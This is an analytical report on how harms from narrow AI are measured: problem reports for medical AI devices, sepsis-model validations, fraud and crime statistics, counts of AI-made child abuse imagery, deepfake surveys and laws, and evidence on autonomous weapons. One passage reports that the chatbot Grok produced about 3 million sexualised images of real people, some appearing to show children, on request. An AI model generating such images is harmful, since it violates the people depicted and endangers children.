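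Reuters also found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only about 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The true share of algorithm errors could be higher or lower than this 8%, since reporters may not recognise such an error or may wrongly blame the software. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one, but outsiders cannot check that conclusion without the recordings.

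### Testing a model on a hospital's own patients

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by comparing what a program predicted with what happened to every patient it scored. The best-known test of this kind was of a model that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals used it to give each patient a continually updated risk score.

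In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. This is the chance that it would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the results per 1,000 stays were:

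- 66 patients developed sepsis.
- The model flagged 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis and 159 did not.
- It missed 44 of the 66.

It caught 22 of the 66 real cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Doctors had not promptly given antibiotics to about five of those 22 patients. Staff would have had to look at 181 patients to find about five whom they might otherwise have treated late.

Epic had reported much better results, partly because it identified sepsis from billing codes. The Michigan team considered the codes too imprecise about when the illness began, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model's performance also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests.

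Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. One of the changes addressed criticism that the first version used antibiotic orders as a clue, so it sometimes raised the alarm after a doctor already had. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

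The researchers set the alert level at each site so that the new version caught 60% of cases. Its published accuracy at two of the sites works out roughly as follows:

| Per 1,000 visits | Michigan | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 18 |
| Caught | 25 | 11 |
| Missed | 16 | 7 |
| False alarms | 165 | 43 |

To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the table, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and MetroHealth at 35, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The table leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught there from 60% to 42%, although a warning would have had little time to help them.

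When both versions had 60% sensitivity, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the old one. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Wong and colleagues did not test whether either version saves lives.

### When the model or its users change

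A test measures a program's performance during one period, and that performance can change later. Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the patients or their data change, as when a new X-ray machine produces darker images. In concept drift, the relationship between the data and the illness changes, so that the same symptoms point to a different disease. Finlayson and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from Epic's first model in April 2020, because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms.

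The program can also change the evidence researchers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may look correct because it prompted a doctor to order both. A useful alert may also look false if it leads to treatment early enough to prevent organ damage. The first effect was probably small at the four sites, since their rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

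Using AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The estimated drop is six percentage points, with a plausible range of about two to ten. A before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes, such as a different mix of patients. If the software caused the drop, the harm occurred while it was switched off, and no problem report would have captured it.

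### Monitoring after approval

Only a comparison across many patients could have revealed that Epic's first model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. But researchers can make such a comparison only at hospitals with the data and staff for it, and they check only the outcome they chose. Problem reports can come from any hospital and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Two of the reports that Babic and colleagues read concerned a remote patient-monitoring platform that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. A study of how accurately the platform recognised emergencies could have missed this fault.

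Regulators have begun to ask for both problem reports and outside tests. In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require makers of medical devices, including software, to monitor their products actively and to report serious incidents within 15 days instead of 30. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances should lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Similarly, draft British guidance would limit five AI tools for prostate scans to a two-year trial, according to Yesil.

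The FDA has mostly consulted and planned. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working lives. It now aims to finish the guidance by autumn 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). It asked for comments in 2025 on how to measure the devices' performance in real use, and in August 2026 on how to regulate and monitor devices that use generative AI. Reuters reports that an FDA unit with about 40 AI scientists lost around 15 of them in early 2025, although the health department says it is recruiting.

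The most practical change involves ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit. In August 2026 it extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI errors (ECRI, 2026). It has since won an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Participating hospitals will supply more than 12 months of data for public dashboards, and recruitment runs until March 2027. This could provide the missing denominators, at least for those hospitals. Hospitals with good records and spare staff are most likely to volunteer, so the results may look better than they would elsewhere.

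The contract doesn't give ECRI the power to stop a hospital from using a device. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference in November that before installing a device, hospitals should decide who has the authority to stop its use (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). He also doubted that a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray is much protection unless the hospital checks how often these glances catch serious errors.

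## Crime statistics and victim surveys

News databases record what journalists hear about. Police figures and surveys rely on reports from victims, so they can include an ordinary fraud or a fake nude that never spread beyond one school. But victims often don't know whether AI played a part.

### The FBI's first AI category

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints about online crime from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first in the series with totals for AI:

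| 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Mean loss | about $21,000 | about $40,000 | – |

A complaint counts as AI-related if it contains a reference to AI. Nobody has to establish that the criminal used AI or that the crime would have failed without it.

These figures may be far too low, because many victims don't notice that AI was used. Listeners in the laboratory trials missed many cloned voices even when they knew some would be fake, and nobody can reliably tell whether a chatbot wrote an email. People over 60 filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones. Criminals may use AI on them less, or they may be less likely to suspect its use.

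Some of the references to AI are also misleading. Fraudsters have long sold shares in imaginary "AI trading robots". A victim of such a scheme will mention AI in the complaint even if the whole fraud consisted of a website and a bank account. The two errors pull in opposite directions:

true AI share = recorded share × share of mentions that are right ÷ share of AI crimes in which the victim mentions AI

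If half the mentions of AI are correct and victims mention AI in a tenth of the crimes that involve it, the true share is 2.2% × 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 11%. If they instead mention it in half of those crimes, the true share is 2.2%. Nobody has measured how often the mentions are correct or how often victims of AI crimes mention AI.

The FBI notes that investment scams with a reported AI link cost victims $632 million, while all investment scams cost them more than $8 billion. It infers that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most investment fraud used no AI.

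The category also doesn't isolate losses from narrow AI. It combines chatbots that imitate an executive's emails with cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities, and gives no separate totals for each tool. The closest available figure is for "distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to these scams, about a fifth of what Arup lost in one fraud.

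The high mean loss is also easy to misread. It looks as if AI doubles what a criminal can take, but investment fraud makes up about a fifth of AI-related complaints and only 7% of all complaints, and it is expensive with or without AI. Across all complaints, the mean loss was about $118,500 for investment fraud and $13,070 for everything else. If the AI-related complaints had cost exactly those amounts, their mean would have been:

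(4,356 × $118,500 + 18,008 × $13,070) ÷ 22,364 ≈ $33,600

The mix of crimes therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. Within single types of crime, the AI-related losses are sometimes larger and sometimes smaller:

| Crime | AI-related complaints | Mean loss, AI-related | Mean loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $123,000 |
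| Tech support fraud | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $1,700 | $1,400 |

Business email compromise usually means tricking a company into paying a false invoice or someone posing as a boss. The category has only 135 complaints, so a few very large losses could account for its high mean. The FBI's breakdown also gives no crime type for about 8,900 of the AI-related complaints, so the comparison is approximate.

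According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimates that online crime cost $148.2 billion in 2025, including unreported losses. It attributes $6.3 billion of that to AI-enabled fraud. Its total and its AI figure are each 7.1 times the FBI's. The federation seems to have applied one multiplier to both, in which case its AI figure contains no new information about AI.

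### A narrower British count

The City of London Police, who lead on fraud for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, count reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor. Such reports rose from 193 in the year to March 2025 to 956 the year after, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud was again the largest category and often began with a fake video of a celebrity. Some victims believed that criminals had used a copy of their voice to get past telephone banking security.

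The British share is much smaller than the American one. Humphreys, a detective superintendent in the same force, reported that the national fraud service received 147,481 reports in the first quarter of 2025/26. At that pace it would receive about 590,000 a year, of which 956 is 0.16%. British and American criminals have access to the same software, so the fourteenfold difference probably has more to do with what each country counts than with how its criminals behave.

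Other statements about British fraud suggest a much larger role for AI than the police figure does. UK Finance (2026), which represents the banks, blames criminals' use of technologies such as AI for a surge in authorised fraud, where victims are tricked into sending the money themselves. Payment Expert (2026) puts losses from authorised fraud in 2025 at £576.4 million, up 19%. That total covers all such fraud, whether or not the criminal used AI. But an automatically written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses* (2026), attributes more than £576 million in losses to scams that used AI. That is 60 times the amount that victims linked to AI in their reports to the police. Neither figure was designed to measure total losses from AI-enabled fraud, which probably lie somewhere between the two.

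### Abuse imagery

Two organisations supply most of the figures on AI-made sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds such material online and gets it removed. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports from the American public and from technology companies, which must report abuse imagery they find on their services.

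The IWF's 2025 figures for AI-generated child sexual abuse material show very different growth depending on the unit counted. Videos rose from 13 to 3,440 (*AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 2026). Reports containing realistic AI material, each of which may cover one image or hundreds, rose from 193 to 491 (*Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). Images and videos together rose by only 14%, to 8,029 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026).

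Those numbers imply something that none of the headlines mention. A 14% rise to 8,029 means there were about 7,040 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. In 2025 analysts found 4,586 still images, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, so the number of stills fell by about a third:

| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | 265-fold |
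| Reports | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | down about 35% |

The annual count of stills can fall even if offenders make no fewer of them. One website can hold thousands of images, and the IWF says that some creators produce large sets showing the same child, so a single discovery can change the total. The number has since recovered. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 alone. The rise in videos is much too large to result from where analysts happened to look, and it coincided with a rapid improvement in video software.

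AI-made images were still only 1% of the 449,298 criminal images the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) acted on in 2025. The true share may be higher, because analysts used to recognise AI images by their polished look, and many now look like grainy, badly lit photographs.

The American figures depend even more on who reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These are the parts of the last figure, rounded down:

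| Reports linked to AI in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI services, with no information police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users putting an abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to say what it was | 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and typing a prompt to make abuse imagery | 30,000 |
| Other companies finding abuse imagery in training data | 12,000 |
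| Users making or possessing AI-made abuse imagery | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat | 3,000 |

Amazon had been checking its AI training data against a database of known abuse images. It filed 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025, and a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes the company as saying that none of them concerned AI-made material. The reports were of photographs of real victims, and they count as AI-related because Amazon found the photographs in AI training data. Most of the well-known jump in reports therefore came from one company's decision to check its data.

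Without Amazon's reports, the categories still add up to about 330,000, nearly five times the total for 2024. Some of that growth probably also comes from AI companies checking more of what users upload. Labelling is inconsistent too. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 files as AI-made, while the companies that filed the reports had marked just over 11,000. AI-related reports are a small part of the 21.3 million that NCMEC received in 2025.

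Children's own reports depend less on company policy. Under-18s in Britain can ask the Report Remove service to take down sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and reports may have risen partly because more children had heard of the service.

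### What surveys find

Surveys can reach victims who never told anybody. The broadest such survey of adults is *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), for which Rebecca Umbach and colleagues questioned more than 16,000 people in ten countries. After they explained what deepfake pornography was, 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims of it and 1.8% admitted to doing it to others.

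In February 2026, UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had images of themselves manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the year before the survey. In some of the countries, one child in 25 was affected. The estimate came from household surveys conducted with the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol, which covered about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 in each country.

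Two smaller surveys found even higher rates. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, reported in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) that 6% of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 had been targets. The consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people for the British police the same year, and 7% said they had been depicted in a sexual or intimate deepfake.

| Survey | Who answered | Period | Victims |
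|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | Adults in ten countries | Ever | 2.2% |
| UNICEF | Ages 12–17 in 11 countries | Past year | Up to 4% |
| Thorn | Ages 13–20 in the United States | Ever | 6% |
| Crest Advisory | Ages 16 and over in England and Wales | Ever | 7% |

These rates do not form a trend, because each survey asked different people a different question. The evidence that the problem is growing comes from the counts, nearly all of which have risen. The surveys provide evidence of its size, and their estimates are far higher than the counts. NCMEC knows of just over 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse imagery who were identified in 2024 and 2025. UNICEF's estimate for one year in 11 other countries is more than 4,000 times as large.

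### How millions of victims become a few thousand complaints

A gap of this size can arise even if both sources are accurate. Suppose the 2.2% found by Umbach and colleagues applies to the roughly 260 million adults in the United States, and that the abuse happened at a steady rate over six years. With invented but plausible shares at each later step, the numbers shrink like this:

- Victims at any time: 5.7 million
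- Victims in one year: 950,000
- One in 20 tells any authority: 47,500
- One in five of those complains to the FBI's centre: 9,500
- One in four of those mentions AI: about 2,400

The FBI recorded 2,527 AI-related complaints of extortion, harassment or stalking in 2025. The match is a coincidence, and not all of those complaints concerned sexual images. But the match shows that ordinary reluctance to report, repeated over several steps, is enough to reduce millions of victims to a few thousand complaints.

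Fraud has a similar gap, although its victims have less reason for shame. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, estimates from its crime survey that people in England and Wales experienced 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. The national fraud service was recording about 400,000 crimes a year, roughly one for every ten the survey estimated. Most of the missing frauds were small. Of the victims who lost money, 70% lost less than £250.

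Surveys also exaggerate, especially when the thing they measure is rare. Some people misread the question or click through without reading it. If 1% of those who were never victims wrongly say yes, a true rate of 1.2% appears as:

1.2% + 1% × 98.8% ≈ 2.2%

A mistake by one person in 100 would therefore nearly double the result. The same error rate would hardly change the result for something common, such as receiving a scam text.

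In the Crest survey, about half of those who said a deepfake had depicted them also said they had told the police. Applied to some 50 million people in England and Wales, the survey's figures would mean about 1.8 million reports. The police there record fewer than 7 million crimes of all kinds in a year, so that many deepfake reports would have been impossible to miss, even spread over several years. Some respondents must have misunderstood the question, counted something milder or answered carelessly.

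Surveys also miss some victims, because people can't report an image they don't know about. If a schoolboy makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it on his phone, the classmate would honestly answer no. The surveys are good evidence that sexual deepfakes affect far more people than the police or NCMEC hear about, but they don't settle whether the true rate for adults is 1% or 5%.

### Added crime or replaced methods

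A criminal who uses AI might have committed the same crime without it. If a romance scammer who used to write his own messages now has a chatbot write them, all his victims could be counted under AI crime even though no extra crime has occurred. The harm AI adds is the difference between the harm that happened and the harm that would have happened without it, and no police force records the latter.

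Much of the evidence suggests that AI has so far mainly helped criminals commit familiar kinds of fraud. The City of London Police describe criminals using it to support existing types of fraud. Banks told Open Banking Limited, which oversees a British system for payments between accounts, that fraud was becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally, and that it was growing broadly in line with payments (*Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026*, 2026). The banks' evidence is anecdotal and concerns only one way of paying.

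The FBI's totals give a rough upper limit on how much AI that victims noticed could have contributed to the rise in reported crime in 2025. Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion. Even if all $893 million in AI-related losses was new that year, it would explain only about a fifth of the increase. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 859,532 complaints for 2024. Complaints rose by about 149,000 in 2025, and AI-related ones could explain at most 15% of that increase. AI that victims did not notice could have contributed more.

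An experiment on phishing suggests how AI could add to crime as well as replace the people who do it. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. Fully automated messages written by a language model got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same as messages by human experts, while generic spam got 12%. A gang that already employed skilled writers would only save wages by using the model, but one that had been sending generic spam could fool more than four times as many people with the same number of emails.

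Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found in 2026 that scam operations that had paid sellers of AI tools took in about $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others. Some or all of this large difference may exist because the most successful gangs are also the most able to buy new tools. Comparing the same gangs before and after they bought the tools would give much stronger evidence.

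The case that AI has added crimes is stronger for sexual images. Blackmailers used to need a real nude photograph, so a child who refused to send one was usually safe from that threat. NCMEC has seen cases in which the child refused and the offender used AI to make a fake image, without which the blackmail would have failed. As far as victims can tell, most sexual blackmail still does not work this way. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, while only 1,764 of its 89,129 extortion complaints mentioned AI.

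A change to one product provides better evidence. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the images that Grok posted over 11 days and estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many of the 3 million were probably legal, and Grok is a general-purpose system. But X had much the same users in November, when they were not making millions of such images there. Many evidently started because making the images had become free and took only a one-sentence request.

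The IWF's totals show no sign that offenders are turning to artificial images and leaving real children alone, as some people hope. Confirmed reports of abuse imagery of all kinds rose from 291,730 to 312,030 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Reports of AI material rose by only 298, too few to have caused the increase or to have displaced much other material. The IWF also says that many AI images involve real children, because offenders train models on photographs of known victims. It believes that viewing such material makes contact abuse more likely, though its counts can't test that.

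### Laws against sexual deepfakes

Governments have acted faster on sexual deepfakes than on most harms from narrow AI. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent has been an offence since January 2024, and making one since February 2026. After sexual deepfakes were discovered at hundreds of schools, South Korea went further in September 2024 and made it a crime to possess or watch them.

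Sexual imagery of children was already illegal in Britain if it looked real, however the offender had made it. Newer offences cover the tools used to make it. Lawal and Jones, in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, describe provisions against AI models optimised to produce abuse imagery. The government has also moved to ban nudification apps. In the European Union, AI-made abuse imagery is not illegal in every member state, according to the IWF, and a directive that would criminalise it everywhere has yet to pass.

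The best evidence on removal comes from an experiment that predates the American act. Li Qiwei and colleagues made 50 nude images of people who did not exist, posted them on X from new accounts, and reported them. They described the results in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024):

| Grounds for the report | Images | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 25 | All, within about a day |
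| Nudity without consent | 25 | None in three weeks |

The platform and the kind of image were the same. The difference was that American copyright law exposes a platform to a lawsuit if it ignores a valid notice, whereas X's rule on nudity was only its own policy. This is a good reason to expect the 48-hour duty to work on large platforms, as long as the regulator enforces it. It will do less about private chat groups or websites whose owners can't be found.

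Evidence that criminal penalties deter people is much weaker. Umbach and colleagues found victims and perpetrators in countries that already had specific laws, and concluded that those laws were not enough to stop the behaviour. But a single survey cannot show how common the behaviour would have been without the laws, and a country may pass such a law because it already has a serious problem.

Police counts are just as hard to interpret. South Korea recorded 180 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024, the year it toughened the law. The law had also created new offences to record, the police were looking harder, and thousands of pupils had just learned that what had been done to them was a crime. Recorded cases could easily rise as much in the first year of a successful law as in the first year of a useless one. Repeating the same survey before and after a change in the law would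 show much better whether the law worked.

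## Evidence from war on autonomous weapons

In a war, usually only the soldiers who launched a weapon know how it came to hit a particular target, and their army seldom publishes what they know. The evidence on autonomous weapons therefore consists of a few investigated accidents, anonymous testimony, wreckage, and the claims of armies and manufacturers.

### How much a person still decides

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People often use the term for weapons that leave more to a person:

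| What the software does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests targets | Approves each target and orders the attack | Lists of suspected militants in Gaza |
| Steers the weapon in the last seconds of flight | Picks the target | Small attack drones in Ukraine |
| Selects and attacks targets | Activates the weapon and sets the area and type of target | The Israeli Harpy drone |

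The Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives at the source. It has been on sale since the 1990s, so autonomous weapons are neither new nor dependent on recent AI.

When a drone operator marks a tank on the screen and software follows it after the radio link fails, a person has chosen the target. The software chooses the target if the operator instead tells the drone to search a valley and attack any tank there. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) spent years in Geneva deciding which systems should count as autonomous weapons. Its draft *Rolling text* (2025) covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the target's characteristics beforehand.

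The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the final wording on 4 September 2026, in a session transcribed by the United Nations. He distinguished between a system sent against a particular formation that the attackers have picked out and a system that decides what to attack within a class of targets. The second kind counts as autonomous. The definition also depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for.

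It makes sense to regulate weapons by what they can do, because a crew may be able to change a drone's mode just before launch. But capability is a poor basis for counting harm, because a drone that can search and attack alone would count as autonomous even when an operator had chosen the target by hand. A tally of deaths from autonomous weapons could therefore include many that a person had decided on.

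### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented accidents with automated weapons happened during the invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and either recommends firing or fires by itself. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had misclassified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the plane's flight path met them. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working, and the battery lacked the communications to give its crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired.

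Soon afterwards, an American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked on to the plane. The pilot fired at the radar and hit a Patriot battery's equipment, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had falsely detected a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. When its crew obeyed an order to make the launchers ready, the system fired without further command.

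A person had specifically approved only the shot at the Tornado, not the one at the F/A-18. Approval gave little protection because the crew had almost no information except the computer's own classification. The Maryland detectives were in a similar position when they checked a face match by looking at the face.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the first month, while Patriots had engaged nine enemy missiles. These figures allow two very different error rates:

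- per friendly sortie: 2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005%
- per Patriot engagement: 2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

Patriots mistakenly engaged about one in 20,000 friendly flights, yet nearly one in five of the targets they engaged was friendly. There were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the engagements.

The Patriot system used in 2003 followed programmed rules, whereas most recent image-recognition software has learned from examples. Its errors are strong evidence that automated weapons can misidentify targets and that crews may fail to catch the mistake, but they don't show how often a modern drone would misidentify a target. The errors are unusually well documented because they killed allied airmen, whose governments wanted an explanation.

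### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many articles about the first killing by an autonomous drone rely on one passage in a UN report. In March 2021 a panel of experts told the Security Council about fighting in Libya the year before, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge, as one of the autonomous weapons involved. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

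The passage does not establish that a drone killed anyone autonomously. It gives no date, place or victim for any strike by a Kargu-2. It attributes the attacks to remotely piloted combat drones "or" autonomous weapons, so a pilot may have carried out any particular strike. It describes the weapons as programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but their users may not have switched that mode on. Photographs of wreckage showed that Kargu-2s had reached Libya, but could not show which mode they were in.

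The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. STM had an incentive to deny this once the story had spread, just as manufacturers have an incentive to advertise autonomy to buyers. An autonomous attack may have taken place in Libya, but nobody has published evidence of one.

### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that an officer might spend only about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

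The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the program right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. This doesn't estimate wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The 90% figure depends on whom the army regarded as a militant, and the check presumably relied on the army's own intelligence.

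The 10% error rate also doesn't count civilians who died beside a correctly identified militant. According to two of the sources, the army was at times willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant, and it often bombed such men at home. If so, far more civilians may have died because the army permitted these bystander deaths than because of the program's errors. Similarly, in the Dutch childcare scandal, software selected people and a human policy determined how badly they suffered.

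The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts, people ordered the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. The accounts differ on how much those people relied on the system, which outsiders could settle only with the army's records.

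### Guided drones in Ukraine and elsewhere

In Ukraine, AI guidance spread mainly because of jamming. A pilot flying a small attack drone by video often loses the signal near the target, where enemy jammers are strongest and the drone is low. With AI guidance, the pilot marks the target while the signal still works, and software steers the drone the rest of the way.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that software that guides drones to a marked target raised the share that hit from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. These figures came from the war effort, not a controlled trial, and they measure only military success. They don't show how often the software switched to the wrong vehicle, for instance when an army lorry passed behind a house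 and a civilian van came out.

AI guidance equipment for drones is now common. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits. There is much less evidence of drones choosing their own targets. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human control. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets by itself. Neither source was independent, and neither gave a case that outsiders could check.

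The evidence from earlier wars is similarly uncertain. In 2020 Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh with the Harop, a drone related to the Harpy. The Harop can home in on radars by itself or follow an operator's commands. Videos of the strikes show what the drones hit, but not always whether an operator or the drone chose the target.

Even organisations that follow autonomous weapons closely describe their current status differently. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in June 2026, calls them "already a reality". In August, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously, as reported in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. At a press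 conference that month, neither organisation could confirm that anyone had ever used weapons of this kind, according to Swissinfo journalist Burkhalter. These statements are compatible if the weapons already in use attack objects such as radars, and the use of weapons that target people remains unconfirmed.

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons say that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in a few instances but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Because these campaigners have good reason to look for such cases, this suggests that the swarms in early forecasts had not become common by November 2026.

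### Why no harm rate exists

Armies don't publish how many attacks their autonomous weapons have made or how many civilians those weapons have wrongly killed or injured. They keep details of the weapons secret so that enemies can't learn to evade them, and few have said how often they use an automatic mode.

Outsiders can't easily reconstruct the missing figures, because an attack drone usually destroys itself. Investigators may recover a processor powerful enough to recognise vehicles, as Ukrainian specialists reported finding in the V2U, but they can't tell from the chip whether a pilot was still in control at the end. For that they would need the drone's log or the operator's recording. Investigators of the Tempe crash had such a log because the car survived.

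People who know how autonomous a weapon was also have reasons to mislead. An army may exaggerate its drones' autonomy to frighten the enemy, then deny that autonomy when a strike kills civilians and someone asks who was responsible. The other side may blame a "killer robot" for a pilot's decision. These biases don't reliably cancel out, so collecting more claims would not necessarily make an estimate more accurate.

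### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

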